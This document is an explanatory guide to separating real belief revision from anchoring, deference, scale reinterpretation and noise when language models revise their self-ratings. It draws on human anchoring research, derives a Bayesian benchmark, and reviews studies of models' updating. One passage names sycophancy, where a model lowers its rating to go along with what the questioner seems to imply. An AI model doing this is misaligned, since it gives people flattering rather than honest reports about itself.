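# How to tell belief revision from number copying when language models revise their self-ratings

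## Why a revised self-rating is hard to interpret

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to a prompt. Researchers sometimes ask models to rate themselves numerically on traits such as how accurate they are, how cautious they are, or how likely they are to give in to a user who is wrong. These numbers are called self-ratings. They are easy to collect, and good ones would be useful, for instance in deciding which of a model's answers a human should check. One way to probe self-ratings is to ask for one, show the model how other models or people score, and then ask again. The figures shown, such as a mean and a spread, are called the reference distribution.

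Suppose a researcher asks a model to rate its accuracy, and it answers 80 out of 100. The researcher then tells it that comparable models average 60 and asks again, and it answers 70. At least five explanations fit this ten-point drop, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model has learned something about itself.

### Five explanations of a ten-point move

The hopeful explanation is that the model is updating, which means changing its answer because of what the new information implies about the question, by an amount that depends on how good the information is. The 60 is relevant because models built in similar ways from similar data tend to make similar mistakes. A model with only a vague idea of its own accuracy should therefore give some weight to similar models' results, and more weight to an average over fifty models on the same questions than to an average over three models on different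 ones. A model that moves equally far in both cases is not updating in this sense, even if the 70 looks reasonable.

The same answer could come from anchoring, the movement of an estimate toward a number one has been shown, whether or not that number is informative. If so, the words about comparable models made no difference, and a 60 from an irrelevant source would have had the same effect. Copying is the extreme case, in which the answer repeats the supplied number. An answer of 70 doesn't copy the 60, but anchoring that moved the rating only halfway to 60 would produce it.

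The model may also be responding to the person asking. In ordinary conversation, repeating a question straight after mentioning a lower number suggests that the first answer was too high. Developers train chat models partly on human approval, and a known side effect is sycophancy, a tendency to go along with what the user seems to think. A sycophantic model might have lowered its rating to 70 without seeing any number, if the researcher had only asked whether it was sure.

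The model may also have interpreted the scale differently the second time. Nobody defined the scale, so 80 out of 100 could have meant 80 correct answers in every hundred or something closer to a good grade. If it works like a grade, the average of 60 shows where the middle of the scale lies, and 70 is a sensible way to say "better than most". The model could then revise its rating to 70 while still expecting to get as many questions right as before.

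The ten-point drop could also be noise. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, point out that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, assigns the same probabilities to the possible next words whenever it receives the same prompt. Its answers vary because the software draws from those probabilities at random. If fifty repeats of the first question would have given ratings scattered between 65 and 90, chance is enough to explain an 80 followed by a 70. The problem is worse if a researcher picks out high first ratings to see whether they come down. Many will, because some of them were high only by chance.

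These explanations can all be true at once. Four of the ten points might come from updating, three from anchoring and three from deference, and we can't determine that split from a single pair of ratings.

### A working meaning of "belief"

Researchers can test whether a model has revised a belief if they treat a belief as a disposition that shows across questions, formats and behaviour. Suppose a model lowers its self-rating from 80 to 70. If it now believes that it gets about 70 questions in 100 right, it should predict about 140 correct answers in the next 200. When asked after each question for the chance that its answer is wrong, it should give estimates that average about 30 percent. If it can pass a question to a human expert for a small penalty, it should do so more often than it did when it rated itself at 80. If only its answer on the 0-to-100 scale has changed, it has not revised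 a belief in this sense.

This notion of belief is deliberately minimal. It leaves open whether models have beliefs in a fuller sense that involves understanding or experience, so people who disagree about that can still agree on the test. It also allows that a model may have no stable belief about its accuracy. For example, before seeing any comparison, a model might rate itself at 80 but predict only 110 correct answers out of 200 and pass most questions to the expert. Its second rating cannot then have revised a belief, because it had no stable one to revise.

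### Anchoring and how to measure it

Psychologists have studied how seeing a number affects people's estimates for about half a century. Plous's textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes the founding experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop on a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65.

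The spin of the wheel carries no information about the United Nations, so movement toward the number it lands on counts as anchoring rather than updating. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number and adjust away from it too little. Paying participants for accuracy did not remove the effect.

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, gave the field its standard yardstick, the anchoring index:

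anchoring index = (estimate after the high number − estimate after the low number) ÷ (high number − low number)

For the wheel this gives (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), which is 20/55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means the numbers shown had no pull on the estimates, and an index of 1 means the estimates ended up as far apart as those numbers. Jacowitz and Kahneman set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of estimates from a separate calibration group that saw no anchors. The anchors are then low and high relative to what similar people would estimate, and the experimenter can pool results from questions with different units.

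The revision from 80 to 70 isn't enough to calculate an index, because the model was shown only one average, 60. The researcher would need a second, fresh run with a different average, say 90. If the model gave a rating of 85 in that run, the index would be (85 − 70) ÷ (90 − 60), or 0.5. Even that would not show that the model had anchored, because the average score of comparable models is useful evidence, and a sensible rater who took it into account would also have an index above 0. The wheel's index of 0.36 does measure a bias, because the wheel's number carried no information about the answer.

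### When the number concerns oneself

A seemingly random number can shift people's judgments of their own abilities, which they probably know better than facts such as the membership of the United Nations. Cervone and Peake (1986) tested this with 62 undergraduates, who saw an "ostensibly random" number representing either a high or a low level of performance on a problem-solving task. A control group saw no number. The students then judged how well they could do on the task, a judgment that psychologists call self-efficacy. These judgments were highest in the high-number group, lower in the control group, and lowest in the low-number group. Persistence on the task followed the same order. A second experiment with 23 high-school students had the same outcome.

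An arbitrary number changed both what the students wrote down and what they did, which complicates any plan to identify updating by its effects on behaviour. By the working definition, something belief-like had changed, but for no good reason. An experiment on language models therefore has to test separately whether a change goes deeper than the rating and whether the evidence justified it. The samples were small, though, and the persistence has another possible explanation, since a student who has just claimed to be good at a task may keep going to live up to the claim.

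People have more information when they judge what they have just done than when they make predictions, as Cervone and Peake's students did. *What have I just done?* (Cheek, Coe-Odess and Schwartz, 2015) tested for anchoring in judgments of this kind. Participants solved anagrams, did sums or walked up a flight of stairs, and then estimated the number of anagrams, sums or stairs. Before estimating, all but a baseline group were asked whether the figure was more or less than a given number. The table shows the average estimates, with the given number in brackets, and the index calculated from them.

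| What people estimated | True figure | After low number | After high number | No number | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams received | 20 | 17.8 (10) | 22.5 (30) | 19.9 | 0.23 |
| Sums solved correctly | 22 | 16.5 (11) | 29.2 (33) | 15.9 | 0.58 |
| Sums solved, absurd numbers | 22 | 19.7 (−128) | 24.1 (172) | no such group | 0.01 |
| Stairs climbed | 23 | 19.9 (11) | 28.0 (35) | 23.2 | 0.34 |

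The sums are the most instructive case. The analysis kept only people who had solved all 22, so everyone's true score was the same, but the high-number group estimated its score at 29, seven more than the number of sums set. The low number had no measurable effect, since the low-number group gave nearly the same answer as the baseline group. Without a baseline, the researchers could not have seen that the whole effect came from the high number.

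The absurd numbers also helped rule out the possibility that participants were only following a hint. A participant might take "more or less than 33?" as a hint from the experimenter, which would make the movement partly reasonable, but nobody can take minus 128 that way. The groups still differed by 4.4 sums. The index is close to zero because the two numbers are 300 apart, which is a good reason not to compare indices from experiments that placed their anchors very differently. In a last study, Cheek and colleagues found that anchors moved people's judgments of their own recent behaviour as much as their judgments of somebody else's. Knowing their own behaviour did not visibly protect people from the anchors, even when they had finished the task moments before. A language model that rates its general accuracy usually has no record of its past answers to consult.

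None of these numbers looked much like a reference distribution. *Effects of Anchoring on Perceived Self-efficacy, Task Persistence and Performance* (2007) reports an experiment that came closer. In it, 256 children in Singapore received invented information about how hypothetical peers had done on a mathematics task, and it influenced their judgments of their own ability. But the resemblance to the opening case also makes the result hard to interpret. A child who hears that other children found a task very easy has a decent reason to expect to do well, so the change in the children's judgments mixes anchoring with updating in unknown proportions.

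### A change in the scale

Frederick and Mochon's (2012) scale distortion theory of anchoring challenges the assumption made so far that a shifted estimate is, or at least indicates, a changed view of the thing estimated. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) explains the theory with the Eiffel Tower. To someone who has just considered 800 metres, lower figures sound small, so that person picks a larger number for the tower than they otherwise would. Their idea of the tower is the same, but a different number now seems to fit it.

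Some findings support the theory. Estimating a raccoon's weight shifts a later estimate of a giraffe's weight, but comparing the giraffe with another object without using numbers does not. An anchor on one scale also usually doesn't affect estimates on a different scale. If self-ratings work this way, the model that went from 80 to 70 has changed only how it uses the numbers from 0 to 100.

Bahník tested the theory with 512 participants in Prague. For each of thirteen objects, such as the Eiffel Tower or a local bridge, a device like a slot machine produced a random number from 1 to 1000, and participants said whether the object was larger or smaller than that many metres. They estimated the sizes only after all thirteen comparisons, so twelve other questions in metres separated each number from the matching estimate. According to the theory, those questions should have overwritten any distortion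 from the number. Yet estimates differed by about 234 metres between the bottom and the top of the range of random numbers, an index of roughly 0.23. The number attached to the previous object made a difference of only 18 metres, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Defenders of scale distortion have replies, and Bahník grants some of them. Participants may have formed an estimate during the comparison and remembered it, or treated each object as having its own scale. The theory also still explains well how one estimate can shift the next, as with the raccoon and the giraffe. Such shifts are a concern when a model is asked to rate ten of its traits in a row on the same 0-to-100 scale.

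A rival account, the selective accessibility model, has nearly the opposite implication. According to this model, the comparison question brings to mind facts consistent with the number, and people then draw on those facts in their estimate. A person who considers whether the tower reaches 800 metres thinks of reasons why it might be very tall. If this is right, the number does change the belief, at least for a while, by skewing the evidence that comes to mind. Showing that a revision was due to anchoring therefore doesn't show that the belief stayed the same.

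Behaviour can help distinguish a change in belief from a change in how someone uses a rating scale, because the latter should not affect what they do. Cervone and Peake's persistence result therefore counts against scale distortion as a full account of anchored self-ratings. By contrast, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, found that irrelevant numbers had large effects on doctors' judgments but made no difference to the treatments they chose. This fits scale distortion, but it also fits a change in belief too small to cross the threshold at which a doctor switches treatment.

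### What researchers have tested in language models

The experiments on anchored self-ratings and on scale distortion used human participants. Studies of anchoring in language models have mostly examined other kinds of estimate, and their results conflict. Shaki and colleagues found no anchoring in GPT-3. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found none in a newer open model on familiar facts, but its estimates of invented quantities moved almost all the way to the anchor. Other researchers have separately studied how models revise estimates in response to evidence, how readily they defer to users, and how well their descriptions of themselves match what they do. Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they take a model's self-rating, show it a comparison of varying quality, take a second self-rating, and check both ratings against what the model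 does.

The findings on factual estimates may not carry over to self-ratings. Bose's model either already knew the answer or had no way of knowing it. Most self-ratings fall between these two cases. A model estimating its accuracy on a set of questions has some evidence, such as how hard the questions look, but no exact figure. People in that position rely partly on the number they are shown, but Bose had not yet tested models on questions of this kind.

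## How far a justified revision should go

To judge whether the drop from 80 to 70 in the opening example was reasonable, given a reported average of 60, a researcher also needs to know how far off the first rating is likely to be and how much comparable models differ from one another. Bayes' rule, the standard method for combining evidence with prior expectations, then gives a number to compare with the model's revised rating.

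### Deriving the benchmark

Suppose that the true accuracies of comparable models follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation t, and that the model in question is an ordinary member of the group. Without other information, the best guess at its accuracy is m, and that guess will typically be off by about t. The first self-rating, y, adds information. Suppose that it equals the model's true accuracy plus a random error with standard deviation s. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the true accuracy is θ is proportional to the product of two bell curves:

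exp(−(θ − m)² / 2t²) × exp(−(y − θ)² / 2s²)

The product peaks where (m − θ)/t² + (y − θ)/s² = 0. Solving for θ gives the benchmark:

revised rating = w·m + (1 − w)·y, where w = s² / (s² + t²)

The weight on the reference, w, is how far the revised rating moves from the first rating toward the reference mean, as a share of the distance between them. It is high when the first rating is unreliable and low when models differ widely, because the group average is then a poor guide to any one model.

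If the first rating is typically off by 10 points and comparable models have a standard deviation of 10, then w is 100/200, or 0.5, and the justified answer is 70. The table shows how the answer changes with the mean and spread of the reference distribution when y is 80 and s is 10.

| Spread t | Weight w | Justified rating, mean 60 | Justified rating, mean 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 64 | 56 |
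| 10 | 0.5 | 70 | 65 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 76 | 74 |

### The spread test

Varying the spread while keeping the mean fixed can distinguish a model that updates from one that always moves halfway to the mean it is shown. When the mean is 60, the model that updates will answer 64, 70 and 76 at the three spreads, while the other will answer 70 at all three.

Changing only the mean is a weaker test. Suppose the true average is 60 and the researcher shows the model a shifted distribution, with every value lowered by 10 so that the average is 50. A model with no reason to doubt these false figures should follow them, so following them doesn't show that it is copying. At a spread of 10, its justified answer falls from 70 to 65, but a model that moves halfway to any number it is shown also answers 65.

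The two manipulations work better together. For a model that follows the benchmark, the anchoring index between the two means equals w. At a spread of 10, for example, the index is (70 − 65) ÷ (60 − 50), or 0.5. It should be 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 at the three spreads, whereas plain anchoring gives the same index at all three.

The spread needs careful wording because it adds new numbers to the prompt. A list of scores from 40 to 80 includes the model's own first rating, so a model anchored on the top score would stay near 80, much as an updating model would. Giving the standard deviation as 5 or 20 has a similar flaw because the larger number goes with the higher justified rating. One remedy is to say how many of fifty models scored within ten points of the average, which is about 48 for a standard deviation of 5 and about 19 for 20. The larger number then goes with the lower justified rating,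 so any pull from the numbers works against the predicted result.

### What else should change the weight

Sample size has only a small effect on the justified rating. An average over n models is uncertain, which in effect replaces t² in the formula with t²(1 + 1/n). At a spread of 10, the justified rating is 70.1 after an average over fifty models and 71.4 after an average over three. The gap is small because even a perfectly known average doesn't determine how far this particular model is from it. Three models also give a poor estimate of the spread, which should further reduce the weight on the average, but an experiment that varied only the sample size could easily fail to detect a correct response.

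A comparison of small and large reference groups could also pick up a model's response to the format. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tested how models revise estimates about coin tosses. When the prompt gave sixteen further observations as a count, the estimates of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B moved about twice as far as when it listed them one by one. The information was the same, so a researcher should present both groups in the same form.

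The reliability of the source has a larger effect. If there is an even chance that someone invented the figures, the justified rating is roughly halfway between 70 and 80. It also matters how closely the reference group resembles current models. Suppose the group consists of older models, whose average could easily differ by 15 points from that of current ones. Adding 15² to t² lowers the weight to 0.24, and the justified rating becomes 75.

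Finally, the weight should depend on how much evidence the model already has about its own accuracy. If a model has just been shown its marks on 200 questions and got 80 percent right, that estimate has an error of only about 3 points, so the model should lower its self-rating only from 80 to 78.5. Moore and Small (2007) start from the premise that people have more information about themselves than about others. The opposite may be true of language models, because their training data can include published results for other models, but they usually have no record of their own answers. A large move toward the reference could then be sensible.

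### Absolute ratings and percentile ranks

The formula applies to absolute ratings, such as a model's estimate of the percentage of questions it will answer correctly. A percentile rank, the percentage of comparable models that score lower, can move in the opposite direction. When the stated mean drops from 60 to 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the justified absolute rating falls from 70 to 65. But an accuracy of 70 is one standard deviation above a mean of 60, at about the 84th percentile, while 65 is one and a half standard deviations above a mean of 50, at about the 93rd. A model that treats a 0-to-100 rating as a percentile rank could therefore be justified in raising it when the stated mean drops.

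People often confuse absolute and relative ratings. In *When good = better than average*, Moore (2007) gave 139 students either an easy or a difficult trivia quiz and asked how they expected to score relative to everyone else taking the same quiz. On a scale from 1 ("well below average") to 7 ("well above average"), the easy-quiz group averaged 4.96 and the difficult-quiz group 3.30, even though the easy quiz was easy for everyone. These ratings correlated more strongly with the students' raw scores (0.66) than with their actual percentile ranks (0.46). Quiz difficulty accounted for 29 percent of the variance in the ratings, but only 14 percent of the variance in students' estimates of their percentile.

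Another of Moore's experiments involved no self-assessment. Participants compared two quiz-takers whose scores they could see. When the scale ran from "much worse" to "much better", people who saw scores of 8 and 9 tended to rate each quiz-taker as better than the other, which is impossible. Their average rating was 4.27, where 4 meant "same". When the labels gave the difference in points, the average was 4.03. The confusion seems to arise when people translate a judgment into a vague scale, and clearer questions reduce it. For a language model, clearer questions would be how many of the next 100 questions it will answer correctly and, separately, what percentage of the comparison models will score lower than it does.

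Researchers shouldn't infer how a model compares itself with others from its estimate of its own score, or the reverse. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, report that on difficult tasks people overestimate their own scores while mistakenly believing they did worse than others. On easy tasks, people underestimate their own scores and mistakenly believe they did better than others.

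### Where the benchmark can go wrong

The derivation assumes that the first rating contains no information about other models, which may be false. In a Bayesian model by Moore and Healy, a person with a high score considers whether the task was easier than expected or they were lucky, so prior beliefs about the task already shape the self-estimate. Collins explains in *Overconfidence* that people's assessments of their own performance therefore lean toward what they expected beforehand.

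Suppose the language model already expected comparable models to average 70, with a spread of 10, and took this into account when it answered 80. Its other evidence must have pointed to 90, since 80 is halfway between 70 and 90. Replacing the expected average of 70 with the reported 60 gives a justified rating of 75 rather than 70. If the model had already expected 60, the report would add no new information and the rating should stay at 80.

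This problem changes the exact answers in the spread test but not their order. For the model that expected an average of 70, the justified ratings at spreads of 5, 10 and 20 are 66, 75 and 84. Since 84 is higher than the model's initial rating, even a move away from the reference mean can be justified. To find out which case applies, the researcher can ask the model to estimate the other models' average and spread before showing it any figures.

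The first rating may also be biased. If a model consistently overrates itself by 8 points and can detect this, it should start from 72, and the justified answer at a spread of 10 is 66. Someone using the uncorrected benchmark would wrongly conclude that the model had moved too far.

The researcher also has to estimate s. Asking the first question fifty times shows how much the model's ratings scatter, but not how far off they are, since a model can be consistently wrong. If its ratings scatter by 3 points but typically miss its measured accuracy by 15, using the scatter as s gives a justified rating of 78, while using the actual error gives 66. To get s right, the researcher has to compare self-ratings with measured accuracy over many sets of questions.

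Even with the right inputs, a justified revision can make an individual rating worse. If the model's true accuracy is 80, the benchmark will on average move its rating to 70. The formula reduces error across the group by underrating its best members and overrating its worst. Educational testers use the same formula to estimate students' true scores from their test results, and Brennan (2022) warns in *Regressed Score Estimates* that its seemingly harmless assumption of a straight-line relationship conflicts with traditional assumptions in test theory. The bell curve also describes models near the top poorly, because the scale stops at 100.

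For these reasons, the spread test's predicted order is more trustworthy than any single predicted number.

### Whether models can update this way

Some models can do the necessary arithmetic almost perfectly. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave six model configurations problems about base rates, meaning how common something is in a group. For example, if a condition affects 10 percent of people, and a test detects 90 percent of cases but also gives a positive result for 10 percent of healthy people, someone who tests positive has a 50 percent chance of having the condition. That chance would be 8.3 percent with a base rate of 1 percent, and 79.4 percent with a base rate of 30 percent. The base rate plays the same role as the reference distribution in a self-rating experiment.

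When asked for a single answer, all six configurations came within an average of 0.002 to 0.022 percentage points of the correct probabilities. The configurations included recent commercial models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

Models did far worse when Jhang embedded similar problems in stories and ran the models without a reasoning stage. Average errors for single estimates ranged from 11 to 26 percentage points across four models, while gpt-oss-120b, which did reason first, was off by less than a tenth of a point. When Qwen3-8B answered on the ordinary percentage scale, 44 percent of its answers roughly reproduced a percentage from the story. In a later test with four models, asking them to work through the arithmetic cut the average error from 5.05 to 0.76 points. A model that fails to update in a quick self-rating may therefore update if the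 researcher lets it reason first.

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, came closer to the spread test. They asked nine models to estimate quantities such as the length of a line or the duration of a conversation, and fitted the same weighting formula to the answers. Then they blurred the images or supplied more information about the usual range, either of which should increase the weight on prior expectations. More accurate models generally shifted their weights in the right direction, but the score counted only the direction of each shift, so a model could score well while adjusting far too little. When the researchers supplied a deliberately biased range, errors grew, as they would if the models relied on it.

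Results are less encouraging when models have to judge the strength of the evidence themselves. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain had Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, estimate an opponent's cards in two-player poker, and compared 1,084 of its estimates with exact calculations. The model severely neglected how common "trash" hands are, giving them a probability of 17 percent when the correct figure was 66 percent. Its revisions were three to six times too large and barely correlated (about 0.06) with the revisions the evidence warranted. A model that revised its self-ratings like this would fail the spread test, because it would move about as far for a wide distribution as for a narrow one. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also found that updates by models in the Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss families drifted away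 from Bayes' rule as games went on.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, checked seven models' revisions against the models' own stated probabilities. Each model estimated the chance that a patient had diabetes from some of the patient's measurements, then saw the rest and estimated again. The researchers also asked each model how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used its answers to calculate what the second estimate should have been. The actual and calculated estimates typically differed by about 24 percentage points for the most consistent model, Llama 3.1 8B, and by about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

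Some of that gap may come from the intermediate question, because it is hard to judge how likely a particular set of measurements is. But for every model except GPT-4o, the added information made the second estimate a worse predictor of the actual diagnosis than the first, and this result doesn't depend on the intermediate question. The models gave one-letter answers, from which the researchers derived the probabilities, so they also had no room for written reasoning.

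The same study found that the models' stated beliefs predicted their actions poorly. Pal and colleagues asked the models for probabilities of future events and then let them bet at market odds. No model bet on the side favoured by its own probabilities more than 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not. The models did somewhat better when a user told them an answer was wrong. They should change their answers more readily when they are less sure of them, just as w should rise with s. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means they always followed this pattern, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44.

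Studies have found errors in both directions. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that every model it tested updated too little, although larger models were more consistent with Bayes' rule. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that models gave too little weight to their own earlier views. They measured how much of a model's original preference between answers remained after it saw an answer from an outside source. Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1 on that preference, measured in log-odds, but on arithmetic problems the models' weights were between 0.20 and 0.65. At a weight of 0.4, a ten-to-one preference shrinks to about 2.5 to one before the new evidence is counted. A model that revised its self-ratings in a similar way would put too much weight on the reference.

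The size of a revision is weak evidence by itself of whether the revision was justified. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the same sixteen pieces of evidence moved some models about three times as far as others, and a large movement could mean either that a model used the evidence well or that it overreacted indiscriminately.

None of these studies used self-ratings, which are harder to revise because the model also has to judge how unreliable its first answer was. A researcher can isolate that difficulty by posing the same problem about someone else. Suppose an examiner whose marks are typically off by 10 points gives a student 80, in a class that averages 60 with a standard deviation of 5, 10 or 20. If a model estimates the student's true level at 64, 70 and 76 respectively, but revises its own rating to 70 in all three equivalent cases,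 poor arithmetic does not explain why its own revisions fail to vary.

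## When a number in the prompt moves a model's answer

A model might handle the examiner's marks correctly and still revise its own rating to 70 at every spread. One likely reason is that the number in the prompt shifts the answer toward it, regardless of what the number means. Researchers have measured this effect on factual estimates, prices and error counts, and their results give a rough idea of what to expect from self-ratings. The clearest experiments use a decoy number that, like the spin of the wheel of fortune, is irrelevant to the question.

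### Early experiments

The 2023 experiment that found no anchoring in GPT-3 used an unusual task. Shaki and colleagues reasoned that anchoring appears only when the answer is unknown, and GPT-3 could already answer the classic questions, so they had it estimate the length of random strings of 40 to 60 punctuation marks. The prompt was a piece of code, and the anchor was the value of an unrelated variable on the line above, either between 10 and 29 or between 71 and 90. Across 840 prompts, the estimates averaged 41.5 after small anchors and 41.3 after large ones.

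In another version, the prompt included a worked example that gave the correct length of a different string, and that length served as the anchor. This reversed the effect, with estimates averaging 45.8 after short examples and 42.0 after long ones, an anchoring index of about −0.06.

These results don't show that GPT-3 was immune to anchoring, because the code gave it no reason to compare the variable with the string. A competent reader of code ignores a variable that the next line doesn't use. Shaki and colleagues also say they could not replicate an anchoring effect that Jones and Steinhardt reported in a 2022 study of language models.

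Lou and Sun (2024) found anchoring in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor telling them to ignore the number removed it. However, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* that the hints in that experiment included facts and expert opinions. An expert's opinion is evidence, so some of the movement in the models' answers may have been justified.

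### How common anchoring is

Huang and colleagues built SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions, to measure how often models anchor. A language model drafted the questions, and people filtered them to keep those that common models could not answer. Sixty are comparison questions, in which the model first answers whether the true value is higher or lower than a given number, for example whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then gives an estimate. The other 40 begin with a decoy, such as a slot machine that stopped on 114, and then ask a question such as how much a pelican weighs. The researchers asked eleven models each question 100 times per condition, except that Qwen3-235B gave only 30 answers to each comparison question.

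A comparison question counted as anchored if the high and low numbers led to significantly different answers and the anchoring index exceeded 0.4. A decoy question counted as anchored if the answers with and without the decoy differed significantly, and by more than 20 percent on average. By these criteria, between 22 and 61 percent of questions were anchored, depending on the model. The table shows five of the eleven models.

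| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Decoy questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |

The larger models mostly ignored the slot machine but still moved toward numbers that were part of a question. They may have treated the number in the question as a hint, or they may have kept their estimates consistent with their first reply, which stays in the conversation. A model that has just answered "higher" than 2,500 would contradict itself by estimating 2,000. A reference distribution is more like the comparison questions than the decoys, because it is about the thing the model has to estimate. A model that ignores slot machines could therefore still anchor on other models'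 scores.

Huang and colleagues' scoring probably overstates anchoring somewhat, especially in erratic models. They dropped the sign of the index, so movement away from the anchors also counted as anchoring. They also ignored direction when scoring decoy questions, and they compared separately sampled answers, which differ somewhat even without a decoy. Anyone testing self-ratings can avoid both problems by keeping the sign and repeating the question without a number to measure how much the ratings vary on their own.

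### Shifts in the whole distribution of answers

A model's most likely answer can stay the same while the probabilities of its other answers change. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance to a rating of 80 and a 40 percent chance to 85. If a low number in the prompt shifts that 40 percent from 85 to 75, the most likely answer is still 80, but the average answer drops from 82 to 78.

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) tested for such shifts by calculating the probability of every whole-number answer from 0 to 100 percent. The experiment covered six small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, and used variations on the wheel-of-fortune question, such as what share of United Nations members belong to the European Union. The prompt included a number from a wheel, spinner or similar device, and the question of whether the true share was larger or smaller than that number.

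When the numbers were 10 and 65, the median difference between the models' average estimates was 7.17 points, an index of 0.13. The index for people in the original experiment was 0.36, although that came from a single question. Estimates still mostly moved toward the anchor when the models saw other pairs of numbers 55 points apart, such as 35 and 90. Llama-2-7B's estimates varied the most and sometimes moved away from the anchor.

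Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the number contributed to the probabilities, by deleting parts of the prompt in all sixteen combinations. This contribution did not always match the shift in the estimates. In GPT-Neo-125M, a higher number often raised the estimate while its contribution fell. The mismatch may occur because the contribution is averaged over all 101 answers, including absurd ones. For self-ratings, the shift in the average answer is easier to interpret.

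An experiment that yields 101 probabilities can look larger than it is, because they all come from one distribution. Valencia-Clavijo therefore warns against treating significance tests on them as evidence about new prompts. Similarly, the probabilities of 101 possible ratings for one trait count as one observation of that trait.

### Certainty and accuracy

A model's certainty before it sees a number partly predicts which questions are more vulnerable to anchoring. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested this with 50 factual questions from earlier experiments on people. They used three models based on Llama-3.1-8B and three 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. Each family had a base model trained only to continue text, an instruction-tuned model trained further to follow requests, and a distilled model trained to imitate the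 stronger DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers gave each model every question alone, after a low decoy, and after a high decoy. For example, the prompt stated that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or 79 and then asked how old Gandhi was when he died. The researchers calculated the probabilities of nine possible answers. They defined certainty as the probability of the most likely answer without a decoy, and inaccuracy as the distance between the average answer and the truth. They measured susceptibility by the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that moves from some answers to others. In the earlier example, where the 85 became a 75, this share is 0.4.

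Models moved less when they were more certain. When certainty was one standard deviation higher, the share of probability that moved was 0.037 lower, or 0.052 lower in an analysis that allowed for differences between models and between questions. Accuracy had no detectable effect once certainty was taken into account, so the slot machine moved confidently wrong models about as much as confidently right ones. The main results held when the researchers expanded the set to 99 questions. When they analysed each model separately, accuracy did have an effect for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

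Part of the link between certainty and resistance is arithmetic. A nudge that multiplies the odds of an answer by 1.5 raises its probability from 50 to 60 percent, but only from 95 to 96.6 percent when the model is already sure. Confident models may therefore have no special defence against irrelevant numbers, though certainty is still just as useful as a warning sign. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* traces how anchors act inside the network.

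High decoys had more effect than low ones. In the instruction-tuned models, 78 to 86 percent of shifts after a high decoy went toward it, compared with 50 to 64 percent after a low one. Random variation would give 50 percent, so many of the shifts after low decoys may not have been anchoring. If self-ratings behave the same way, a model that rates itself at 80 will be pulled less by an average of 60 than by an average of 100, and an experiment that shows the model only low averages could miss the effect.

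### Known facts and invented quantities

The most extreme results so far come from Bose, who asked gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, about familiar general-knowledge facts and about invented quantities that it could not have known. The prompt either described the task as routine estimation or said it belonged to a study on anchoring bias. It also gave the model an agreeable personality, a sceptical one or none. Each of the twelve combinations produced 150 to 160 usable answers.

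On familiar facts, the median anchoring index was exactly 0 in all six combinations. On invented quantities, it ranged from 0.90 to 1.01, so the model roughly repeated the anchor. Bose gives about 0.49 as typical for people. Telling the model that the study was about anchoring did not reduce the effect. With no personality, the index on invented quantities rose slightly, from 0.95 to 1.01. By contrast, in Bose's conformity experiment, the same model went along with a group's wrong answers only when the prompt named the experiment.

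A median can be 0 even if the anchor affects a large minority of answers. It also doesn't show the 3 to 4 percent of answers about invented quantities in which the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher.

An index near 1 may be reasonable, even though it looks like severe bias. Suppose someone asks whether a kilogram of an invented spice costs more or less than 400 coins. A reader who has never heard of the spice or the currency should probably guess something near 400, because people rarely ask such questions about absurd values. Likewise, in the benchmark from the previous section, an almost worthless first estimate has a very large error s, so the weight on the reference is close to 1. Bose therefore gives equal standing to the explanation that the model was rationally using the only available signal.

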